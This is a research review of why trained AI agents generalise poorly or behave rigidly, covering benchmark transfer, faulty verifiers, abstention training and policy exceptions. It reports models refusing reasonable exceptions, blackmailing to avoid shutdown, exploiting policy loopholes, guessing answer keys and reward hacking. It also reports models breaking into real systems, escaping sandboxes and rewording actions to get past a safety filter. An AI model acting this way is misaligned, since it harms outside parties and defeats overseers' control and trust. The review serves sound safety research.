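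*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages, and reports the effect of each stage separately. One stage, on general tool-use tasks graded by fixed rules, raised the model's score on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of general tool use, from 35.0 to 42.8, and its score on τ²-bench's retail tasks from 74.0 to 83.8. Three more stages followed, on coding, web search and open-ended conversation. The finished model scored 45.3 and 85.3 on the two benchmarks, so training on quite different tasks did not undo the gains.

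These benchmarks were not entirely unfamiliar to the model. The stage was meant to improve performance on them, and the model had already trained on about 3.6 million examples of general agent tasks, including a public dataset named after τ²-bench. Chang and colleagues also say that some of their conclusions rest on experience rather than full comparisons. The results show that the recipe works, but they don't show which part of it makes the skills transfer.

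### What might separate good transfer from bad

Realism, variety, the starting model and the quality of the verifier could each explain why some training transfers better. None of these studies varied realism while keeping the other factors the same. Realism cannot be essential, though, because agents trained on synthetic tasks also improve on tasks they have not seen.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the other three. Its agents work by typing commands into a computer's terminal, and its training method is called RIVER. For reinforcement learning, the researchers use about 3,500 synthetic environments selected from TMax, a much larger collection.

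To test the effect of task variety, the researchers sorted the tasks into eight types and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on all eight or on fewer. The narrowest training set included only debugging and systems tasks. The next table gives the percentage of roughly 300 new tasks that the model solved after each kind of training.

| Type of task | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on two types | Trained on all eight |
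|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 43.5 | 52.2 | 54.3 |
| Systems | 26.2 | 46.4 | 52.4 |
| Building software | 34.4 | 45.9 | 42.6 |
| Data | 29.2 | 47.7 | 56.9 |
| Graphs | 28.1 | 53.1 | 68.8 |
| Numerical | 45.5 | 57.6 | 69.7 |
| Security | 21.9 | 46.9 | 40.6 |
| Text | 44.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| All tasks | 32.3 | 49.2 | 53.9 |

Training on two types produced more than three quarters of the total gain, and the model improved on all six types it had not practised. Training on four types did about as well as training on eight. The two-type version used only about 800 environments, so some of its disadvantage may come from having fewer tasks. Variety in subject matter seems to matter less here than variety in levels did for the CoinRun agents. But all these tasks share the same terminal and way of giving commands, which BabyAI and WebShop do not.

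Yao and colleagues think the model carries general working habits over between the task types. These habits include inspecting the files before acting, checking the result before finishing and abandoning an approach that fails. In their account, earlier training gives the model specific skills, such as installing software or running a test, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to use them. After the model was trained on the two types, its habits had also changed on the other types.

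They also tested how well habits and skills predict success. When comparing a random successful attempt with a random unsuccessful one, a statistical model based only on the agent's habits identifies the successful one 74% of the time, up from 64% before reinforcement learning. A model based on the type of task and the skills the agent used does so about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

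A habit can predict success without causing it, so the team changed two habits directly. Rewarding the agent for checking its work before finishing made it check more often but did not improve its overall results. Penalising it for repeating itself reduced repetition and improved its results. The penalty applied only when both a command and its output closely resembled those of an earlier turn, so the agent could retry a command without penalty if the output was new. This is one of the few experiments in which reducing a rigid-looking behaviour also made an agent more successful on unfamiliar tasks.

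The model's earlier training also affects how well it transfers. Yao and colleagues trained two copies of the model on about 13,600 example trajectories each, one set covering a narrow range of skills and the other a wide range. The copies did about equally well at first, but after the same reinforcement learning, the copy trained on the wider range did substantially better on the four outside benchmarks. The examples also came from different sources, so breadth may not be the only reason.

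In an earlier experiment, two models trained in the same environments, with a reward that gave partial credit for passing some of the tests. Both improved on the training tasks, but the model that had seen only a narrow set of examples before this training got worse on outside benchmarks, apparently because it learned to satisfy a few tests and then declare the task finished. The other model, which had seen a larger and wider set, improved on those benchmarks too.

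Yao and colleagues consider verifier quality more important than the number or variety of environments. They had GPT-5.4 inspect the TMax environments, and it classified only 35.8% as sound. They then removed the environments that GPT-5.4 could not solve in two attempts. For models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, training on the remaining environments produced average gains 106% larger on one terminal benchmark and 30% larger on another than training on the full collection.

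The selection also removed tasks that were too hard, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the verifiers. The results for the full collection come from the TMax team's own report, and the two training setups differed slightly. The selected set probably still contains faulty tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 independently reviewed 15 environments that GPT-5.4 had classified as sound, and classified only six of them as sound.

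Most of the faults also made the verifier too lenient rather than too narrow. In 40.4% of the TMax environments, the main problem was that the tests could pass without the agent doing the task. In one, the agent had to write a script that generates a report, but the tests never ran the script and only checked the report for certain lines.

Some verifiers rejected correct work. One task required the agent to make a web server listen on 127.0.0.1:8080. The agent wrote exactly that in the server's settings, but failed because the test accepted only a line with the number 8080 and no address. Yao and colleagues removed both kinds of fault together, so their results support training with accurate verifiers but cannot show how much of the improvement came from no longer punishing correct solutions.

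## Training on exceptions, impossible tasks and reasons

If an agent is rigid because its training never included a change of plan, adding tasks that require one should make it more flexible. Researchers have tried this with broken tools, unanswerable questions, company policies and ethical dilemmas. The added training usually fixed the kind of case it covered, but the improvement on other kinds of cases varied a lot.

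### Adding faults to example solutions

The SFT agent that Lv and colleagues trained had seen only successful attempts, and it almost never refused when an essential tool failed. As a remedy, they altered 30% of its training examples in three ways, a method they call Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning:

- Altered feedback: a tool returns an unexpected message, such as a notice that another tool has replaced it, and the example shows the agent correcting its call.
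- Unrecoverable errors: a tool fails, nothing can replace it, and the example ends with a refusal.
- Renamed tools: the names and documentation of tools appear in different words or with meaningless additions.

Lv and colleagues tested the agent at four points in training. With the altered examples, it refused 97.8% to 99.6% of the tasks that a fatal error had made impossible, compared with 0.0% to 0.3% without them. The table shows the effect of each alteration alone after 800 training steps. The first three columns of figures give the change in accuracy from the ordinary world. These changes do not match the differences between accuracies that the team reports elsewhere, so it is safest to compare them only with one another.

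| Training examples | A familiar tool gets a different job | An error names a replacement tool | The lookups work in reverse | Impossible tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| With altered feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| With unrecoverable errors | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| With renamed tools | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
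| With all three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Each change to the training examples mainly fixed the weakness it targeted. An agent trained to recover from altered feedback coped well when an error message named a replacement, but it still answered nearly every impossible task. An agent trained to refuse handled impossible tasks well but coped poorly with those errors. These results support the idea that the original failures came from gaps in the examples. They also suggest that the agent learned separate responses rather than a general habit of checking what the situation allowed.

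The renamed tools are a partial exception. They greatly reduced the loss when the lookups worked in reverse, even though rewording a tool's description does not reverse anything. Lv and colleagues think that unreliable names forced the agent to pay attention to each tool's documented function, which would explain the result because the new order was also in the documentation. Of the three additions, this one had the effect most like judgment, because it helped with a kind of change that it did not include.

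The near-perfect refusal rate is weaker evidence of judgment. The added examples showed a refusal after a fatal error, and the test called for the same response to the same kind of error. An agent could pass by learning to refuse whenever it sees that sort of message. It did not refuse after every failure, since it still did well when an error named a replacement, but it may have told the two messages apart by their wording alone. A harder test would use the same error message in two tasks, only one of which has another tool that would work. *HERA* follows this principle by pairing possible and impossible tasks.

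### Rewarding "I don't know"

Lv and colleagues tried their remedy only with SFT. Song and colleagues found that their maths models rarely refused unanswerable questions after reinforcement learning. They tested a similar remedy by changing the mix of problems in that training.

The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini model to turn solvable competition problems into unanswerable ones, for instance by deleting a fact. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers beginning with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. If the problem doesn't say that the numbers begin with 1, it has many possible answers. A model earned a reward of 1 for solving a solvable problem or for answering "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else.

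The table shows how often four models refused unanswerable questions after ordinary training and after training in which unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the original problems.

| Model | Maths, ordinary training | Maths, 10% unanswerable | Factual, ordinary training | Factual, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
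| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The smallest model hardly changed when a smaller share of its training problems were unanswerable, but it refused about 90% of the time when the share was 30%. It may have refused so rarely at first that the smaller share produced few refusals to reward.

Every problem in this training still had a single rewarded answer, so a set of such tasks can teach a model to choose between answering and stopping, as long as each is the right choice on some tasks. This is good evidence that the loss of refusals came from the choice of tasks and is not an inevitable result of rewarding outcomes.

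The models improved on factual questions even though they had practised refusing only in maths. But all the factual test questions were unanswerable, so a model that refused every one would have scored 100%. The maths results are more reassuring, because the models still solved most of the ordinary problems they had solved before. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on a set of school-level problems, and the largest loss for any model was 10 percentage points, on a set of only 40 competition problems.

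Some of that loss may come from models refusing problems they could have solved. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewrites and found that about 13% were faulty, so training may sometimes have rewarded models for refusing a problem that had an answer. The loss also grew with the share of unanswerable problems. When half the problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems was about 45%, down from about 55%.

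### Doubts that do not reach the answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on a much wider range of questions that have no definite answer. One question gives a drug's prescribed dose in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. A model passes if it says what is missing, expresses uncertainty or declines to answer.

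Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did this 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Both had learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, so the figure does not isolate the effect of rewards in reinforcement learning.

Tülu 3, a family of open models with a saved copy from each stage of training, gives more direct evidence. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, mostly made the model better at holding back. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards later made it worse. On questions with missing context, however, the model got much worse at holding back during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning examples contained too few such questions. If so, the same gap can arise under supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement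 learning.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question and then gave a definite answer anyway. Giving one of them more room to reason made it more accurate on solvable problems but no more likely to decline to answer, and on one set of maths problems it became less likely to decline. In a related result, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to act on the distinction. The reinforcement-trained agent in Lv and colleagues' map world likewise noted that the distance tool was unavailable and then made up a distance.

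These models had apparently kept some ability to recognise an impossible question. Kirichenko and colleagues got them to use it more by adding a general instruction describing when not to answer, and the models did not decline questions they should have answered much more often as a result. This remaining ability may be why adding a fairly small number of unanswerable problems to training works so well. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

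### Policies that people would make exceptions to

An agent should stop when a task is impossible. In other cases, it can follow the procedure, but doing so would defeat the procedure's purpose. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) compared how people and language models handle such cases. In one scenario, a shop accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Of the people asked, 72.7% would accept the return, while the models nearly always refused.

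The study has ten scenarios, each with six versions that differ in how far the request departs from the policy. In one, a friend asks for flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10. If the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% of people would buy it. People also considered the size of the departure. Most would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside a shop's delivery area, but 90.6% would refuse one 15 miles outside it. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

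Asking the models to reason more did not help much. When DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it wrote that spending the extra cent might upset the friend. When they told it to judge by virtues, it wrote that the purchase would be a small breach of integrity. A prompt for step-by-step moral reasoning only narrowed the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

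The researchers then trained two models on people's verdicts, either alone or with people's explanations. The table shows the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points. In the last column, the test scenarios differ from the one used in training.

| Model | No extra training | Verdicts only | Explanations | Explanations, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
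| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

For GPT-4o, training on 50 explanations per scenario worked better than training on 303 verdicts, although the two results cover slightly different sets of scenarios. For Gemini, which had 303 of each, verdicts alone worked somewhat better. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide, but their results support this only for GPT-4o.

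The improvement on new scenarios matters more here, because a model that had learned only to buy slightly overpriced flour would not be expected to treat deliveries differently. The team also checked whether the trained models had simply become more lenient overall, and concluded that they had not.

None of this shows why the models were strict to begin with, because the team tested finished commercial models and could not separate the effects of their training stages. The team quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in October 2025 that reinforcement learning seems to leave models "mortally terrified of exceptions". He appears to have been talking about overcautious code and programming exceptions, which are errors that interrupt a running program, rather than exceptions to company policy.

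The study also required a yes-or-no answer. A real agent in the shop could message the friend about the extra cent, which may be better than either answer. The majority view is not always a good standard. In another scenario, 79.1% of people would immediately approve welfare benefits for a family earning one dollar more than the limit, which a real caseworker may have no authority to do. The participants were members of the American public, and DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that professionals might follow the rules more closely.

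### Copies of the test, advice and stories

Anthropic has compared training on correct actions with training on the reasons for them, in models whose fault was close to the opposite of strictness. In tests with fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes did serious wrong to achieve a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this was largely due to a gap in the training, rather than to some part of the training that encouraged it. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, while in the tests the model worked by itself with tools.

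They first generated tens of thousands of scenarios that closely resembled the tests, selected about 10,000 attempts in which the model declined to misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those. The table shows how often the model still misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
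| Close copies of the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Close copies, with responses that discuss ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the right situation removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. To get better responses, the team gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people, then trained it on the responses without those instructions. The action was the same in both sets, but the responses in the second were more likely to include reasoning about what was right, whereas in the first the model might simply ignore the chance to do wrong.

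The advice examples look much less like the tests. In each, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight asks what to do, and the model replies but takes no action itself. Training on this set worked as well as training on one 28 times its size. It also produced the best overall result on a broader automated audit of behaviour, whereas training on close copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such copies, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

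Training on the advice had little effect without a rewriting step, so the subject of the advice alone doesn't explain its success. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, training left misbehaviour at 19%, barely below the original rate. Kutasov and colleagues believe the rewritten replies work because they teach ethical reasoning. That is plausible, but rewriting could have improved the replies in other ways, and the experiment doesn't separate these possible causes.

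In further experiments, the team taught the intended behaviour through documents instead of example conversations. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well, then on a small amount of ordinary conversation. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

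The team also took conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and, without changing the request, added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions. The tools were of no use for the request, but reinforcement learning on a mix that included these versions still reduced misbehaviour on the tests faster. Moving the coin in a few *CoinRun* levels similarly varied a feature that had always been constant, so the agent could no longer rely on it.

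These experiments measured harmful behaviour, not whether a model reorders its tool calls, so applying their results to rigidity is an inference. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards in environments that encourage it. Teaching a model reasons beforehand may therefore offer limited protection if a narrow verifier keeps rewarding the wrong thing.

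### How far such training carries over

Examples of good behaviour can be interpreted in more than one way. A model trained on a thousand examples of an AI declining to blackmail an engineer could have learned to respect people's privacy, or just to be careful with emails about affairs. The same underspecification left A then B open to several explanations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of intended values, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models could end up with different values. The documents seem to have determined how the models interpreted the examples.

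Such methods have not solved the problem. In December 2026, seven months after Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote on behalf of an Anthropic research team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

There is also evidence that training aimed directly at a measured fault can carry over to other tests and models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents tried to improve scores on several public benchmarks at once. Their best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark they had not used, in long simulated conversations and in larger models. Training against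 several different tests of one fault may be less likely to produce a narrow fix than copying a single test. Reducing a well-defined fault is also a more modest goal than shaping a whole character, so the two findings need not conflict.

### When a fixed rule is better

More flexibility is not always better. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours good judgment over strict rules, but it gives several reasons for keeping some rules firm. Rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to spot, do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make it harder to talk a model into behaving badly.

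The torn shirt illustrates the last point. People accept the return because the customer isn't to blame, but an agent usually has only the customer's word for that. If claiming that an item was damaged in the post always secures a refund, dishonest customers will learn to claim it, a risk that doesn't arise with the extra cent for flour. A shop might reasonably require a photograph every time, even though this will inconvenience some honest people.

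Askell and colleagues think firm rules make most sense where mistakes would be severe, where a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would encourage attempts at manipulation. In these cases the rule still serves its purpose even when breaking it would look better, so an agent that keeps to it is not rigid in the sense used here.

Askell and colleagues also try to explain the rules they keep, partly because they expect unexplained rules to have wider effects than intended. Suppose a model learns always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not help the person. They worry, based on their current understanding, that the model might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and act that way in other situations. *Teaching Claude Why* reports weak results from training on correct actions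 without reasons, which fits this view but does not test it directly.

Training on exceptions therefore needs cases where the agent should follow the rule as well as cases where it should make an exception, just as training on impossible tasks needs possible ones. The delivery scenario includes both, since people approve a tiny departure from the rule and refuse a large one. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues gave each model a single message, so they did not test whether a customer could wear down an agent trained to make exceptions by inventing better and better reasons. They leave longer conversations to later work.

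## What current models do when the expected path is blocked

When something blocks the expected way to finish a task, several recent commercial models have looked for other ways, including some their developers did not want. An agent that only repeated a sequence of steps learned in training would not do this. The best-documented example comes from a customer-service benchmark, and the most serious ones come from security tests that Anthropic ran in 2026.

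### The basic-economy ticket

In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, an agent handles bookings for simulated customers and has to follow a written policy that forbids changes to basic-economy reservations. Some customers ask for a change anyway, and the grader treats a refusal as the correct response.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes two ways in which the model got around this rule:

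- Upgrade first: the policy let basic-economy passengers change cabin class, and let passengers in higher classes change flights. The model upgraded the customer and then changed the flights, with the option of downgrading again afterwards.
- Cancel and rebook: the model cancelled the reservation and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

The policy's wording allowed each step, but the grader marked these attempts as failures. Nobody had told the model to look for loopholes, but several versions that Anthropic tested during development kept finding them.

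Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three Claude models passed.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1 | 87.8 | +17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 77.4 | +7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0 | 77.9 | +14.9 |

The correction fixed several faults in the tasks and their grading, so the loopholes account for only part of the 17.7-point gain. Opus 4.1 gained nearly as much, although Anthropic describes the loopholes only in connection with Opus 4.5. The correction also changed how models compared, since Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level on the original tasks but more than ten points apart on the corrected ones.

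The airline tasks in the original τ-bench had similar problems. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions were inconsistent with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. When the researchers excluded these tasks, the average chance that an agent would pass a task in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

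They found the faulty tasks partly by looking for ones that more capable agents failed more often. This pattern is a useful warning sign of a narrow verifier, because a better agent is more likely to think of a solution the designers missed.

### A better answer or a broken rule

Anthropic has interpreted the airline case in two ways. In its January 2026 guide to testing agents, it wrote that Opus 4.5 failed the test as written but found a better solution for the customer. The system card is more critical and describes a gap between following the letter of an instruction and its spirit.

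The choice between these readings depends on the rule's purpose. Airlines can sell basic-economy tickets cheaply partly because passengers give up the right to change them. A customer who upgrades pays the difference in fare, and so arguably buys the same flexibility as everyone else in the higher class. Downgrading the customer afterwards is harder to defend, because the customer then has both the cheap ticket and the new flight. Anthropic treats any change of flight as something the policy was meant to prevent. An employee who was unsure could ask a supervisor what the airline intended.

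Anthropic then reworded the policy to say explicitly that it was meant to prevent every route to a modification, not just direct ones, and the model stopped using the loopholes. This shows that the model had not learned a fixed routine of upgrading and rebooking. It does not show that the model had begun to consider the rule's purpose, because the new wording literally prohibited both routes. A more informative test would explain why basic-economy tickets are inflexible, without adding a new prohibition, and check whether the model still used the loopholes.

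Opus 4.5 and the models that refused to spend one cent more than a friend's $10 limit on flour both followed the exact wording of an instruction. This helped the customer in Opus 4.5's case but worked against the friend who wanted flour. The studies used different models and tasks, so the similarity is only suggestive.

An airline also has a practical reason to prefer a plain refusal. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 τ-bench tasks in which the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade, although the two models scored similarly on the benchmark. Both models are old, but the result shows that an ordinary score may not reflect how easily customers can talk an agent out of a rule.

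If a developer had used the original airline tasks for training, the grader would have penalised an upgrade as heavily as a careless mistake. The model would probably have learned to refuse. The reward would have been the same whether it learned this as a fixed response to the words "basic economy" or as respect for the airline's intentions.

### Security tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a computer in a fictional scenario. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

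The four models responded differently to signs that something was wrong:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.
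- An internal research model first concluded that it was working in a copy of the whole internet. It stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task when it could no longer reach its target, and tried seven more times later. It had no way to end the task, and went on to break into outside systems.

Anthropic's researchers then restarted three of the models from points within these runs and changed what they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model usually kept going when restarted from the point where it had stopped, so its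 good decision may have been luck.

Anthropic identified two recurring faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task they had been given.

Unlike in the other cases, Opus 4.6 tried to stop, which was the right response, but the test had no way to accept it. A developer who wants agents to stop when they should has to give them a way to do so.

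Anthropic disclosed more cases in October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models bypassing restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and the limits of a tool for reading web pages. The company judged these cases much less severe, with minimal effects on the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a security test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

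One of the October cases did not involve a blocked path. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions had banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions, among other things, but "did not rule out form submissions". As in the airline case, the model did something that the instructions allowed but their writer would not have wanted.

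### Flexible about methods, reluctant to stop

Of the four signs of rigidity, these models hardly showed the failure to switch methods after one fails. When one method did not work, they tried others, sometimes for many hours. They did badly at stopping when they had no permitted way to finish. The small agents in Lv and colleagues' map world also rarely stopped, but they tended to make up an answer, while the larger models were skilled enough to find a method that worked but that they should not have used.

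This behavior is closer to goal misgeneralization than to following a procedure. If these models have learned to finish the task but not to stay within the limits the user would set, more practice at changing plans could make them better at getting around restrictions.

Anthropic built simulated tests to study this more systematically. In one, models had a security exercise with no solution within the permitted scope. In another, they had software and data tasks they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, an area meant to contain them. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model did something severely harmful in the first test or tried to leave the sandbox in the second.

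| Model | Security exercise: severely harmful action | Software and data tasks: attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

These figures are probably higher than the rates in ordinary use, because another AI system ran the tests and tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models that did severe harm in the security exercise also correctly said that some or all of what they saw was fake.

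The same models still look very different in the two columns. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of the security exercises. A model that respects a boundary in one kind of task evidently may not respect it in another, just as training on one kind of exception often fixed the model's behavior only for that kind.

Anthropic also tested what would have happened if a safety filter had blocked individual actions during the original incidents and given the model the reason. In a limited number of trials, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target. Mythos 5 often tried something similar, and the filter blocked it again. This looks a little like the repeated searches of the agent trained in ALFWorld, though Mythos 5 was making small changes to get past the filter.

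### What Anthropic found about the causes

Anthropic does not attribute any of this behaviour to training on tasks with only one accepted solution. It found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Mild forms of this reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of the training attempts Anthropic examined for five models. They did not become more common as training went on, as they should have if the rewards had consistently favoured such reasoning.

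Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned about its grader during training. In 42.1% of the attempts that Anthropic flagged, it reasoned that the tests would not check whether it had followed an instruction. In another 15.5%, it tried to guess the answer key. In one case, it worked out that the correct answer was 7 but gave 6 because it thought the key probably listed 6. GPT-5.2 similarly added a parameter that it expected hidden tests to check.

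One would expect this behaviour from a model that had often met verifiers with wrong or arbitrary answers, but it was rare. Anthropic flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of Mythos 5's attempts, and the model guessed the key in only about 0.3% to 0.5% of all attempts. The figures do not show whether the guesses earned any reward. Mythos 5 also sometimes persisted too little, making up an excuse to give up in 18.6% of the flagged attempts.

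Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models try to leave their sandboxes more than others. It deliberately trained one version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking. That version carried out a simulated attack on another company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. The suspected fault is therefore a verifier that accepts work it should reject, which is the opposite of the fault in a narrow verifier.

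A shortage of tasks that reward stopping may also have contributed. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 before its release. The first trained partly in environments designed to teach appropriate boundaries. In one example, the developers made an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The second version trained without these environments, and its rewards also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

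The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic had also worried that the environments made the model lazy. It now thinks they were not particularly to blame, that removing them was a mistake, and that the removal probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

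A later experiment supports this view. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning and continued training it on a wider range of such environments. The researchers then scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

| Model | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Midway through training | 5.2 | 6 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
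| Trained with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

This is the closest evidence here to a controlled experiment on a current frontier model. It is consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that adding some unanswerable problems restored most of the lost refusals in much smaller models. But it measured how the model reasoned, not how often it stopped, and the added environments may have taught the model more than one thing.

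Impossible tasks can also do harm if they get into training by accident. In some of Mythos 5's simulated computer tasks, a fault made the intended solution unavailable. The model sometimes invented data or bypassed warnings, and its stated reason was that the website was not real. Such behaviour appeared in about 0.025% of all its training attempts and became less common during training. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these tasks. An impossible task probably teaches restraint only if the verifier counts stopping as the correct response.

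### Questions and patches in everyday coding

Many users give an agent incomplete instructions for a piece of software. In that situation, the agents in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* usually did not ask what the user meant.

One possible reason is that models get no reward for asking questions. Another, suggested by Mythos 5's training, is that developers may deliberately discourage questions because too many annoy users.

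In the earlier example, an agent has to email a contract to Dana, but the address book lists two Danas. If the agent can now ask which one the user means, the reply lets it finish correctly, and each question reduces the full reward of 1 by 0.2, then asking earns 0.8. Guessing earns 0.5 on average, so the agent should ask. If earlier messages make it 90% likely that the user means a particular Dana, choosing her earns 0.9 on average, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

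That is reasonable when a mistake is easy to correct, but not when the contract is confidential and the user would much rather answer a question than risk sending it to the wrong person. The reward would have to be lower for choosing a wrong recipient than for leaving the task unfinished.

Anthropic penalised only unnecessary questions, but if its training process sometimes misjudged a useful question as unnecessary, the model would learn to ask less often in general. The comparison between the two versions of Mythos 5 cannot show how large this effect was, because the second version also lacked the environments that rewarded stopping.

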